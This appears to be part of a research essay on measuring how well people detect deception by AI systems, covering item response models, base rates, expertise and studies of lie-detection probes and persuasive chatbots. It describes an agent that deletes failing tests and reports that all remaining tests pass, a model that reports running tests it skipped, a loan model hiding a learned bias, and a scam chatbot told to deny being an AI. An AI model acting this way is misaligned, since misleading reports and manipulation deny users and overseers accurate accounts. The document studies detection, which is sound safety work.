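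For deception, the table of counts is the hard part. Unlike students' majors, which a university has on record, experience reading hundreds of AI transcripts isn't recorded in any census. An evaluator would have to run a separate survey or rely on rough substitutes such as occupation and education.

Poststratification tables can be very large. *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (2019) combines age, sex, ethnicity, education, state and income into 2,577,744 possible cells for the United States, of which 929,082 appear in the researchers' census-based table. *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data* (2023) states the assumption that the sample represents every cell in the population. No ordinary survey could meet that assumption with so many cells, so in practice the regression has to supply estimates for the cells with no respondents.

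A regression can estimate results for groups missing from the pilot, but whether the estimate is reasonable depends on which groups are missing. If the pilot has no programmers over 60 but includes younger programmers and other people over 60, the regression can combine the effects of occupation and age, assuming they add up. If the pilot has no lay people at all, the data contain no information about how lay people differ from researchers. Ordinary weighting then can't produce an estimate, and a Bayesian regression's estimate of the difference comes entirely from the analyst's prior assumptions.

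### Asking a language model to make the adjustment

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about human populations, so evaluators might hope to use them in place of missing participants. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, gave five models a test question, a description of the people who had answered it, and those people's success rate. The models then estimated the success rate of a wider population, allowing for differences in age, schooling, health and so on.

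The researchers checked the estimates by using the models to predict a full sample's results from one subgroup's, and the outcome varied by test.

| Test | Average error with no adjustment | Average error after a model's adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Public reasoning tests (ICAR) | 6.8 points | 3.0 to 4.3 points |
| School mathematics and science (TIMSS) | 12.9 points | 12.1 to 16.4 points |

All five models improved on the raw subgroup figures for the reasoning tests, but three of them made the figures for the school tests worse. The adjustments also changed the order of difficulty on the school tests. The raw subgroup rates correlated at 0.83 with the full results, while the adjusted rates correlated at only 0.53 to 0.71. When Romero and colleagues grouped countries by how well the adjustments worked, the correlation averaged about 0.59 in a group of mostly Western and English-speaking countries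 and about 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, Finland and Egypt.

These checks covered only people who had already been tested. No one knows the world population's true success rate on any item, so the final extrapolation remains unchecked. A language model also has less to draw on here, because research on how people judge deceptive AI transcripts is much scarcer than data on school mathematics. I would use such an adjustment to decide whom to recruit next, not as a substitute for recruiting them.

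### Corrections inside the IRT model

Weighting raw scores is awkward if the researchers and the lay people judged different transcripts. A multiple-group IRT model handles this by fitting one set of item parameters for everybody and a separate distribution of ability for each group g:

θ in group g ~ Normal(μ_g, σ_g²)

The analyst fixes the researchers' mean ability at 0 and their standard deviation at 1, and the software estimates the mean and standard deviation for the lay group. To predict how the public would do on an item, the analyst averages the chance of success over each group's ability distribution, then weights the researchers' average by 2% and the lay group's by 98%. This gives the researchers little weight in the baseline, but their 600 judgements still help to estimate the items' relative difficulty.

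The estimated ability gap between researchers and lay people depends on the model. If all the transcripts are equally hard, accuracies of 75% for researchers and 55% for lay people imply a gap of about 0.9 logits under the Rasch model, with a standard error of 0.17. Under the chance-floor model, the gap is 2.2 logits, with a larger standard error of about 0.8 because that model is imprecise near 50%.

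Latent regression replaces the separate groups with background variables:

θᵢ = γ₀ + γ₁ × expertiseᵢ + γ₂ × educationᵢ + εᵢ

The coefficients γ measure how ability changes with each variable, and ε is the part of ability the variables don't explain. If the only variable is expertise, coded yes or no, this is a multiple-group model in which both groups have the same spread of ability. The regression can also use years of programming or hours spent with chatbots. To get a baseline, the analyst puts the population's values into the equation and converts the resulting abilities into expected scores.

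The equation above assumes that a year of education makes the same difference to researchers and lay people. It also requires the variables to vary separately. If every researcher in the pilot has a doctorate and no lay person does, we can't tell from the data whether being a researcher or having a doctorate matters, and the prediction for a lay person with a doctorate in history is a guess.

Both methods need a change for deception detection, because a person's background may affect their suspicion without affecting their skill. In the model of the judge's answer described earlier, bias (β) and sensitivity (δ) should each have their own regression or group averages. A small pilot will give an imprecise estimate of the difference in sensitivity between researchers and lay people. If 30 researchers and 10 lay people each judge 20 transcripts, the standard error of that difference is about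 0.33, nearly as large as the average human sensitivity of 0.36.

### Joining two scales through anchor items

If the expert pilot is already over, the evaluator can ask a lay group to judge a few of the same items, called anchors, and use them to convert the experts' scale into the lay scale. The advantage is that lay people need to judge only the anchors, since the experts' answers supply the difficulties of the other items.

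When an analyst calibrates the anchors separately in each group, each anchor gets two difficulties. The mean–sigma method finds the straight line that gives both sets the same mean and standard deviation:

A = SD(b, lay) / SD(b, expert)

B = mean(b, lay) − A × mean(b, expert)

The analyst then converts every value on the expert scale. Difficulty b becomes Ab + B, ability θ becomes Aθ + B, and discrimination a becomes a/A. This changes only the scale's zero point and unit, so the predicted probabilities stay the same.

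Suppose three anchors have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on the expert scale and −0.2, 1.0 and 2.2 on the lay scale. Then A = 1.2 and B = 1.0. The average researcher, at 0 on the expert scale, is at 1.0 on the lay scale. An item that only researchers judged, with b = 0.5 and a = 1.2, has a difficulty of 1.6 and a discrimination of 1.0 on the lay scale. Under the chance-floor model, the average researcher has a 68% chance of getting it right and the average lay person 58%.

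The example uses three anchors to keep the arithmetic short, but a real link needs more because sampling error distorts A. Sampling error makes the estimated difficulties more spread out than the true ones, especially in the smaller group. Suppose the anchors' true difficulties have a standard deviation of 0.4 logits in both groups, so that A should be 1. With 200 expert judgements and 30 lay judgements per anchor, the standard errors of the difficulties are about 0.14 and 0.37 under the Rasch model. The observed standard deviations would then be about 0.42 and 0.54, giving an A of nearly 1.3, which would stretch every difference in difficulty between items by almost 30%.

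An analyst who uses the Rasch model can avoid this by fixing A at 1 and estimating only the shift, B. With ten anchors, the shift would have a standard error of about 0.13 logits. The anchors still have to be typical of the test. If they are all transcripts that people judge by tone, the estimated shift will be wrong for transcripts where the proof of deception is in a log.

### Do item parameters depend on the sample?

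The usual argument for IRT is that its item parameters do not depend on who took the test. Romero and colleagues contrast this with classical test theory, where an item's difficulty is the share of a group that answers it correctly, so it changes with the group. They note that the analyst must still estimate IRT difficulties from some group's answers.

Simulations in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) support the argument. Kang simulated security products tested on different sets of attacks, with one weak product facing only easy attacks and one strong product facing mostly hard ones. Rankings by average score correlated at 0.81 with the true rankings, while the two-parameter model recovered the true order. But Kang generated the data from the two-parameter model itself, with 500 trials for each pairing of product and attack. The simulation therefore shows how well IRT can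 work when data are plentiful and its assumptions are true, but not whether those assumptions hold for people judging deception. Kang also warns that the method needs overlap in the items given to different test-takers, and that non-random gaps in the data can bias the results. Such gaps would occur if researchers skipped the transcripts they found ambiguous.

The first condition for sample-independent difficulties is that the model has the right form. If 75% of experts get an item right, the chance-floor model predicts that 63% of people one logit lower in ability will too, while the Rasch model predicts 52%. Both models fit the experts' answers to that item equally well, so those answers can't show which prediction is right.

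Using the wrong model form also makes the estimated item difficulties, which are treated as fixed, change with the ability of the sample. Suppose the chance-floor model is true, and experts get one item right 75% of the time and another 90%. Fitting the Rasch model to the experts will put the items 1.10 logits apart. Among people whose ability is one logit lower, the success rates are 63% and 80%, and fitting the same model will put the items only 0.82 logits apart.

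The groups must also overlap in ability. If 29 of 30 experts judge an item correctly, the estimated log-odds of a correct judgment have a standard error of about 1. Under the Rasch model, the 95% interval for the probability that people two logits lower in ability judge it correctly then runs from about 35% to 97%. If all 30 experts are correct, the item's difficulty has no finite estimate without a prior assumption. Expert pilots are therefore least informative about the easy items, where the public may well differ most from experts.

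Finally, the items must work the same way in both groups. Suppose a model's report sounds smooth but contradicts its log. Researchers who read the log get this item right 90% of the time, and lay people who judge the tone get it right 40% of the time. On a second item, which has no log, researchers get 50% right and lay people 45%. The groups are 2.6 logits apart on the first item and 0.2 on the second, so no single difference in ability can describe both. Tests for differential item functioning, which a later section covers, can find such items only if enough people from both groups have judged them.

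IRT can therefore fill in missing judgements for people who were in the pilot, but using it to estimate how other kinds of people would perform requires an assumption that evaluators can't check with the pilot data. For a public baseline, an evaluator with a fixed budget would usually do better to recruit lay people than to refine a correction.

### Does expertise matter here?

In the examples so far, experts have had a 20-point advantage. If experts and lay people were equally accurate, a pilot full of experts would need no correction to estimate the public's accuracy. Research on people who detect lies professionally suggests that the two groups are about equally accurate when judging strangers' statements.

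Bond and DePaulo counted people as experts if their jobs exposed them to lies, including police officers, judges, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors. In 20 comparisons where experts and others judged the same messages, experts did slightly worse, by a fortieth of a standard deviation (d = −0.025, 95% confidence interval −0.105 to 0.055). On a 16-message test, where scores have a standard deviation of about 12.5 percentage points, even the upper end of that interval would give experts an advantage of only about 0.7 percentage points.

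When averages were compared across different studies, experts scored 54.5% and nonexperts 53.3%. The gap shrank to half a point after Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other features of the studies, such as whether judges could hear the sender. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) likewise concludes that professionals who routinely assess credibility do no better than others. Some groups, such as secret service agents, have scored higher, although *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* notes that critics attribute those results to chance. Two correctional officers kept their high scores on a retest, which is harder to attribute to chance, but two people have little effect on a profession's average.

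Experts seem more suspicious than other people. After the same adjustment, they called 52.0% of statements true, while other people called 55.8% true. If half the statements were lies, these figures and the adjusted accuracies imply the following.

| | Experts | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 53.8% | 53.3% |
| Accuracy on lies | 51.8% | 47.4% |
| Accuracy on truths | 55.8% | 59.1% |

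A baseline that reported only the share of lies detected would rise by more than four points if the evaluator recruited professionals, although their overall accuracy is almost the same as that of non-professionals. This figure is approximate because Bond and DePaulo had data on accuracy from more studies than on how often people answered "true". When both groups judged the same messages, the difference in suspicion was smaller (54.1% against 55.7% called true) and not statistically significant.

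Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's guilty!*, found a similar pattern by applying signal detection theory to research on investigators. Neither training nor prior experience affected how well people told truth from deceit, but both appeared to make them more likely to answer "deceit", a tendency Meissner and Kassin call investigator bias. According to Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), the law enforcement community assumes, on little if any evidence, that investigators can become highly accurate judges of truth and deception.

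Confidence can grow with experience even if accuracy doesn't. In *Strong, but Wrong*, police officers and students gave similar ratings of their own ability to detect lies, but officers with more years of service rated themselves somewhat higher (r = 0.21). None of the participants reported training in lie detection. Asking people whether they are good at detecting deception may therefore measure their length of service or their self-assurance.

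In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked people to rate short news texts on sliders for whether a person or a machine had written them and whether they were legitimate or fake. People who reported more familiarity with fake news were more accurate about the source (r = 0.35) and about authenticity (r = 0.29). Loth and colleagues describe this as an effect of domain expertise.

The first correlation may have another explanation. Machines had written about 98% of the texts, which the participants didn't know, so someone who answered "machine" every time would have been right about 98% of the time without any skill. People who know a lot about fake news may suspect machines more readily, just as people who detect lies professionally more readily suspect lying. On average, the participants rated human and machine texts almost identically, so they showed little skill that expertise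 could explain.

Other reasons for doubt are that familiarity was self-reported and that 68% of the participants had been to university. The reported counts also conflict, because 1,054 people who each rated at least five texts would have produced at least 5,270 judgements, not 2,318. To distinguish skill from suspicion, a study would need a balanced set of texts and an objective test of expertise.

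Neither body of research establishes whether specialists are more accurate than lay people on AI transcripts, where specialists may have evidence to check. An evaluator could find out by giving the same 40 transcripts, half of them deceptive, to 30 specialists and 30 lay people. If people within each group are about equally skilled, the difference in accuracy between the groups would have a standard error of about two points, so the study would usually detect a gap of six points or more. The evaluator should compare the groups separately on transcripts with and without checkable evidence, although each comparison would be less precise.

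## Whether test items resemble deception as it occurs

Even a carefully calibrated human baseline describes performance only on the kind of test that produced it. Evaluators usually want to know about performance elsewhere, such as how often people would notice that an AI agent had misreported its own work. Psychologists discuss this gap in terms of ecological validity. *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments* gives a common definition of the term, the relationship between people's performance on a test and their behavior in real-world settings. For deception, that relationship is hard to observe because nobody records the lies that succeed. Evaluators usually have to judge verisimilitude instead, which is how closely a test's demands resemble everyday ones.

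*The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, a critique of the term, quotes the psychologist Ulric Neisser's warning that an artificial experiment may differ from the everyday world "in crucial ways". The warning is useful only if someone specifies the differences, and in deception detection an evaluator can check for at least six.

| Feature | In most tests | In everyday use |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Half the items are deceptive | Deception is usually rare, and its rate unknown |
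| Stakes | The sender may win a small bonus | Someone may lose savings or a job |
| Suspicion | Judges know that some items are lies | People are busy with something else |
| Interaction | Judges read or watch a fixed item | People can ask questions, and the sender can adapt |
| Access to evidence | Judges have only the statement | People may have logs, records and time |
| Lies mixed with truths | One label covers the whole statement | A few details in an accurate account are false or missing |

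Researchers can correct for the base rate arithmetically, but they need new data to address the other features. High-stakes lies are especially hard to collect. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) describes one of the few such datasets, which contains videos of court trials with labels based on the evidence and the verdict. Verdicts can be wrong, so these more realistic items have less certain labels.

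Suspicion matters most when the baseline is meant to represent ordinary users. Asking people whether a transcript is deceptive tells them that it might be. An evaluator could instead ask them to decide whether to approve the work in the transcript, and record who raises doubts unprompted.

If judges can question the sender, each judge produces a different transcript, so no two judges see the same item. The columns of the response matrix then have to represent senders or scenarios, and a column's difficulty depends partly on how well judges ask questions.

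### When lies are rare

A judge who calls 47% of lies and 39% of truths deceptive, close to the human averages, is right about 47% of lies and 61% of truths. If half the items are lies, the judge's accuracy is 54%. If 1% are lies, accuracy is 0.01 × 47% + 0.99 × 61%, or about 61%. The judge's skill hasn't changed, but the test now consists almost entirely of truths, which this judge gets right more often.

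However, the judge's accusations are almost always wrong. Among 10,000 messages, of which 100 are lies, the judge accuses 47 liars and 3,861 honest senders, so about 1.2% of the accusations are right. A judge who never accused anyone would be 99% accurate but would catch no lies.

An accusation multiplies the odds that a message is a lie by the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, here 47/39, or about 1.2. If only 1% of messages are lies, that ratio would have to be 99 for half the accusations to be right. A judge who catches 47% of lies would then have to falsely accuse only about one honest sender in 200.

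The base rate of lies can also determine whether people or an AI system look better. The AI judges in Markowitz and Levine's experiment caught most lies but believed few truths. If half the statements were lies, the AI judges would score 53% and the human judge 54%. If 1% were lies, the AI judges would score 20% and the human judge 61%, although their sensitivity is about the same.

Running the test at a realistic base rate would waste most of the judgements. A thousand transcripts would include only ten lies, and one judge's hit rate would have a standard error of about 16 points. It is better to use a balanced set, report the hit and false alarm rates separately, and calculate the accuracy for each base rate of interest. The calculation assumes both rates stay the same when lies are rare. Judges who seldom see a lie may stop looking for them, so some judges should take a version with few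 lies as a check.

### When is a model's false statement deceptive?

In research on human liars, the experimenter usually knows who lied because the participants followed instructions or reported their own beliefs. A language model's false statement could be a lie, a mistake or a line of fiction. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that evaluators lack examples they can label with confidence. They focus on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. Whether a statement counts as strategic deception depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

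Observers can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they can guess what it wants, such as food or safety. With a language model, they are unsure of both its goals and its beliefs. A model that only chats also takes no actions apart from its statements. When two of its statements conflict, an observer can't easily tell which one it believes.

Some apparent deception may be just a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice isn't necessarily trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that assessed loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favoring certain nationalities and penalized it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have planned to hide its reasons or just acquired a habit of phrasing. Researchers can test for this by changing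 what the listener appears to believe and checking whether the behavior changes. For example, if a dog whines to be let out and keeps whining when its owner plainly doesn't believe it, the whining is probably a learned habit.

Role-play creates a different ambiguity, because a false statement may be part of a story rather than an attempt to deceive. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who has a security breach to hide from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply included stage directions about the agent's posture and gaze, as if it were writing fiction. When the researchers asked it who would likely write prompts like those in MASK, it often named an AI safety researcher. An actor who speaks false lines isn't deceiving the audience, and the same may be true of a model that treats the scenario as a story.

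A prompt can also change what the model believes. Evaluators often determine what a model believes in one conversation and then label a contradictory statement in another as a lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. But in the MASK scenarios, Gemini almost always gave its real identity once they told it to stop role-playing. If the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, Gemini was being honest when it said it was Qwen, and this method would wrongly label its answer a lie.

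Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and find each useful but incomplete.

| Workaround | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|
| Label known falsehoods and ignore intent | The evaluator still has to know what the model believes |
| Use the model's written reasoning | Some deception may not appear in the reasoning |
| Train a known belief into the model | The evaluator must check that the model really holds it |
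| Collect cases from ordinary use | Each case has more possible explanations |
| Test on simple cases and hope the results carry over | Checking this requires well-labelled complex cases |

When labels are ambiguous, judges can score well by using the wrong skill. Suppose 50 transcripts are labelled "deceptive" but ten of them are role-play. A perceptive judge who recognises 90% of the real deceptions and calls 90% of the role-play honest agrees with 37 of the 50 labels, or 74%. A judge who calls every false statement deceptive agrees with all 50. If the two do equally well on the honest transcripts, an IRT model will give the second judge the higher ability estimate.

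An evaluator can reduce the problem by asking whether a statement is false, whether the sender knew it was false and whether the sender meant to mislead. Transcripts of agents at work are easier to label than chat transcripts because they contain actions. If a model reports running tests but its log shows that it chose to skip them, the log is evidence that the model knew the report was false.

### Deception with and without instructions

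The easiest way to obtain a deceptive transcript is to tell a model to deceive, but users worry about models that deceive without being told to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every prompt contained a scenario, a true fact and a question about that fact. The instructed version also included an instruction to be honest or to deceive, while the spontaneous version included only an incentive to deceive.

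Luikham then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate honest from deceptive responses. Probes trained on spontaneous deception reached 98% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on honest and deceptive items) on instructed deception. The best probe trained on instructed deception reached 89% on spontaneous deception, compared with 93% for a probe trained on spontaneous deception.

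Transfer was much worse when the probe also had to classify the type of deception. After training on instructed examples, it correctly identified over 99% of honest responses but only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. A detector that performs very well on instructed deception may therefore misidentify the type of spontaneous deception.

The kind of deception differed too. On a scale from 0 to 100, spontaneous responses averaged 6.2 for fabrication and 49.7 for omission. Given only an incentive, this model mostly omitted information, so a test made of fabrications would not represent its deception well. However, these scores depend on the scenarios, which another language model wrote.

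A language model also labeled the spontaneous responses. In a check on 120 responses, it agreed with a human rater 85% of the time about fabrication and 82% about omission. It sometimes marked a response as an omission just because the response didn't repeat every available detail. The study tested probes, not people, so it doesn't show which kind of deception human judges would find harder to detect.

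### What a lie detection competition left out

In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build the best detector of lies by language models. The organizer, Cadenza Labs, defines a lie in *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) as a statement that the model believes to be false. It infers belief from what the model consistently says, including when it is under no pressure to lie. EleutherAI, whose team led the public leaderboard for most of the month, objects that this definition ignores intent. The definition would count a false answer as a lie even if the model had just announced that the answer would be false.

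The competition measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing gives 0.5. The organizers' own baseline, a language model reading the transcripts, averaged 0.96 on one of the two validation sets and 0.56 on the other, so the first set was nearly solved from the start. EleutherAI's best method that didn't look inside the suspect model reached 0.93 across both sets.

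That method relied heavily on checking facts. A small trusted model answered the user's question itself, broke the suspect's reply into separate claims and judged whether any were false or misleading. This works when a lie contradicts common knowledge, but it does not require recognising an intention to deceive.

Another experiment by EleutherAI shows that a judge can do better than chance even when the reply contains no evidence of deception. The team chose 60 trivia questions that a suspect model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. It paired all 120 with the same reply, "I don't know", which was a lie only for the questions the model could answer. Three AI judges still reached AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76, apparently by using their own knowledge to guess what the suspect knew. A person whose knowledge overlaps less with the suspect's would find the same items harder.

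Because the definition covers only statements, it leaves out much of what can go wrong in a long task. Suppose an agent deletes three failing tests and reports that all the remaining tests pass. The report is true but misleads the user. EleutherAI warns that deception in such work may consist of omission or distorted reporting, without any clearly false claim, and that these cases are harder to label and detect. The competition therefore provides good evidence about checkable falsehoods but very little about misleading reports. Luikham had also planned to study distortion, but struggled to get the model to produce it spontaneously.

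People judging an omission need to know what a complete report would have included, so access to the agent's log and the expertise to read it matter especially for these items.

### Lies inside mostly true accounts

Human liars also stay close to the truth. In *When lies are mostly truthful*, Loconte and Kleinberg (2025) asked 1,042 people to describe a real event from their lives and then write a second version with lies that would bring them an advantage. Someone who had been in a car accident, for example, might exaggerate the damage to claim more money. The participants then marked the false parts, which made up 32% of the words on average. More than a third of the lies drew on the writer's past experience.

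The researchers trained several classifiers to tell the two versions apart. The best, a fine-tuned version of the language model Llama-3-8B, was right 64% of the time. An earlier model that had reached 79% accuracy on other collections of lies reached only 56% here.

Statements with more lies were easier for Llama to classify. Those it classified correctly contained 5.3 marked lies on average, compared with 4.4 for those it got wrong. But the rank correlation between the number of lies and the model's estimate that a statement was deceptive was only 0.10. The amount of false material is therefore a plausible predictor of difficulty, but probably a poor one by itself. The study had no human judges, and people might respond differently to the amount of false material.

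Even texts labeled truthful can contain deception. In an earlier study that Loconte and Kleinberg describe, people wrote about their friends and then marked what was deceptive. They marked 37% of the material in the deceptive texts and 29% in the supposedly truthful ones, so a judge would have had some reason to suspect one of the truthful texts.

An evaluator can handle mixed statements by asking judges to mark the passages they doubt. Each passage then becomes an item with its own label. Passages from the same statement form a group, so the model needs the extra term for grouped items described earlier.

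### Cues that change between datasets

If lies had a common style, an evaluator could calibrate items on one collection and expect similar results on another. Velutharambath and colleagues tested this with arguments that people wrote for claims they did or didn't believe, such as that camels store water in their humps. A text counted as deceptive if its writer didn't believe the claim, whether or not the claim was true. The researchers collected 1,999 texts in German and 804 in English.

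They then measured features that earlier research had linked to lying, including pronouns, negative emotion and sentence complexity. None correlated significantly with deception in any of their three collections, two German and one English. Four older English datasets contained some significant cues, but these were weak and inconsistent. A standard measure of how authentic a text sounds indicated truth in two collections of opinions, but deception in one collection of free-topic statements and one of personal plans.

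The classifiers followed the same pattern. On one of the older opinion datasets, trained models scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on F1, a measure that combines the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its calls that are right. On the new collections they scored close to 0.5, which is what guessing would give. Larger language models did little better, and asking smaller ones to reason step by step mostly made them call more texts deceptive.

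Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that earlier successes probably came from quirks of the datasets. Their own task may also have removed real cues, because the writers were arguing a position on request, as in a school debate, and had little to lose if nobody believed them. The researchers tried to raise the stakes by promising a bonus for convincing arguments and, in the two later collections, by saying that the texts would appear in a public forum, but the writers still risked far less than someone lying to an employer.

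Detectors of AI lies have a similar problem. EleutherAI tested five probes on a wide range of deception datasets, and each probe gave honest examples higher suspicion scores than deceptive ones on at least one dataset. An item's high discrimination in IRT may therefore reflect a quirk of its dataset. A judge who has learned the quirk will get a high ability estimate that doesn't carry over to other material.

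### Manipulation measured by what people do

Resisting manipulation differs from detecting it, so a test of manipulation should record what people do after someone tries to manipulate them and compare that with what they would have done without the attempt.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, ran such a test with 1,242 participants. Quiz takers answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Most of them chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded in persuading the quiz taker.

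When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human did. When the answer was wrong, they chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human. These rates include people who would have chosen the wrong answer without persuasion. Quiz takers who worked alone were right 70.2% of the time. Deceptive arguments lowered this to 55.1% with Claude and 62.4% with a human, so Claude's effect was about twice as large.

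In a follow-up with another language model, DeepSeek v3, deceptive arguments succeeded 34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for human persuaders on the same kinds of question. This comparison is weaker because the human results came from the first experiment. Both models are also much older than those in use in late 2026.

Romance scams work over a longer period. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) simulated the trust-building stage over one week. Participants texted two partners every day and believed that both were human. One was a chatbot built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with delayed replies, typing errors and instructions to deny being an AI. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The chatbot persuaded 46% of participants, and the human persuaded 18%. Participants also reported more trust in the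 chatbot (p = 0.007).

Only 22 people completed the study, after ten had withdrawn, so the percentages represent ten people who complied with the chatbot and four who complied with the human. Because everyone had both partners, the strength of the evidence depends on how many people complied with both. An exact test gives a p-value of 0.03 if all four who complied with the human also complied with the chatbot, but 0.18 if none of them did. The chatbot recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some of the gap may reflect which app people preferred. The human partners had six hours of training, far less practice than a professional scammer has.

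### Persuasion attempts as test items

IRT can model resistance to manipulation if each persuasion attempt is an item. For a quiz like the one Liu and colleagues used, a suitable model is

log-odds(person i answers question j wrongly) = bⱼ − θᵢ + zᵢⱼ(πⱼ − ρᵢ)

Here bⱼ is the question's difficulty and θᵢ is the person's knowledge. The direction of persuasion, zᵢⱼ, is 1 if the persuader argues for the wrong answer, −1 if the persuader argues for the right answer, and 0 if there is no persuader. πⱼ is the strength of the attempt and ρᵢ is the person's resistance, so their difference is the attempt's pull on that person. Without the knowledge term, an expert who already knew the answers would look resistant to persuasion.

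The average results from the first experiment fit this form surprisingly well.

| Persuader | Wrong answers | Log-odds | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | −0.86 | |
| Claude, for the wrong answer | 44.9% | −0.20 | +0.65 |
| Human, for the wrong answer | 37.6% | −0.51 | +0.35 |
| Claude, for the right answer | 17.6% | −1.54 | −0.69 |
| Human, for the right answer | 22.0% | −1.27 | −0.41 |

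Each persuader moved quiz takers toward wrong answers nearly as much as toward right ones. After accounting for what they already knew, quiz takers seem to have given Claude's bad advice about as much weight, on average, as its good advice. This calculation is rough because log-odds based on group averages hide differences between people and questions.

The equation also shows why high resistance isn't always desirable. Someone who ignores all advice has a high ρ, just as someone who suspects every message has a high hit rate. To measure whether people reject bad advice specifically, the analyst should estimate a separate resistance for each direction.

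People may differ more in resistance to manipulation than in lie detection. Each quiz taker faced about five deceptive attempts, so luck alone would give individual compliance rates a standard deviation of about 24 points. With Claude as the persuader, the observed standard deviation was 31.7 points, which leaves a true spread of about 21 points. Some of that spread reflects knowledge of the quiz topics. It is still far larger than the spread in people's ability to judge strangers' lies, which is a few points at most, so IRT would have real differences to measure.

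The attempts aren't independent, however. Compliance with Claude's deceptive arguments fell by about 1.6 points with each further question, while compliance with human persuaders' arguments stayed level. After people had firmly rejected one of Claude's wrong answers, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The item response model therefore needs a term for the number of earlier attempts, or for whether the person has already caught the persuader deceiving them.

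A week-long scam provides too few items. It gives one response per partner, so collecting 20 responses from each person could take months. An evaluator could also record responses to smaller requests along the way, such as a request to share a phone number, but would then have to check that these responses predict compliance with the final request.

### Predicting difficulty from item features

Evaluators can't pilot every kind of deception, so they may want to predict how hard a new kind will be. Ordinary IRT estimates each item's difficulty separately and provides no prediction for an item that nobody has judged. Explanatory IRT adds a regression that predicts difficulty from the item's features. In the model of judges' answers, the suspicion term becomes

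sⱼ = λ₁q₁ⱼ + λ₂q₂ⱼ + … + εⱼ

Each q is a feature of item j, such as the share of false words or whether a log is available. Its coefficient λ is the feature's effect on how suspicious the item looks, and ε is whatever the features don't explain. A feature can also make lies and truths easier to tell apart, so sensitivity needs its own regression:

sensitivity of judge i on item j = δᵢ + κ₁q₁ⱼ + κ₂q₂ⱼ + …

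Suppose access to a log raises sensitivity by κ = 3 and has no effect on general suspicion. For the average person (β = −0.28 and δ = 0.36), the log-odds of calling a deceptive item deceptive are −0.28 + 3.36/2 = 1.40, a chance of 80%. The log-odds of calling an honest item deceptive are −0.28 − 3.36/2 = −1.96, a chance of 12%. Accuracy on a balanced set rises from 54% to 84%.

Predictions for single items remain uncertain. If difficulty has a standard deviation of 0.4 logits among items with the same label and the features explain half of that variance, the unexplained part has a standard deviation of 0.28 logits. The 95% range for an item with a predicted success rate of 54% then runs from about 40% to 67%, even if the coefficients are right. The average of 50 new items is much more predictable because their deviations largely cancel.

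Item features, like judges' background variables, have to vary independently of one another. A pilot should therefore include enough fabrications and enough omissions among both its instructed and its spontaneous lies.

Extrapolation is riskier still. The regression cannot estimate the effect of a feature that never varied in the pilot. If everyone knew they were looking for lies, the data contain no information about unsuspecting people. Extrapolation is also risky when a feature goes far beyond its tested range. Results from statements in which a third of the words are false may not apply to a long report with one false sentence.

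Effects may also combine in ways the pilot did not show. In the example above, the judges knew deception was possible and all read the log. If only one user in ten opens the log in everyday use, and the rest judge by impression, average accuracy will be about 57% instead of the predicted 84%.

An evaluator can test the method by leaving out one whole setting at a time, such as all the customer service transcripts, and predicting its difficulty from the others. The style cues that changed direction between datasets would probably predict difficulty poorly, while access to decisive evidence is more likely to predict it well. If the predictions are no more accurate than the average difficulty of the other settings, the evaluator will have to collect human judgements in the new setting.

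## Whether people and models can be placed on one scale

Most studies compare people with an AI system by putting two percentages side by side. IRT could instead place people and models on a single ability scale, but only if each item works the same way for both.

### Side-by-side accuracy

*Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) offers one of the most direct comparisons between people and a model. Participants described something they planned to do at the weekend and then a false plan, with a £2 bonus if a later reader believed it. The researchers trained a classifier built on BERT, an early language model from Google, on the resulting 1,536 statements, always testing it on statements left out of its training. The classifier judged about 66.9% of the statements correctly. Another 510 people each judged one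 statement without help, and 46.5% of them were right.

The accusation rates in the study let us separate skill from suspicion.

| | Unaided people | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46.5% | 66.9% |
| Lies called lies (H) | 15.7% | 80.8% |
| Truths called lies (F) | 22.7% | 47.1% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | −0.26 | 0.94 |
| Criterion, c | 0.88 | −0.40 |

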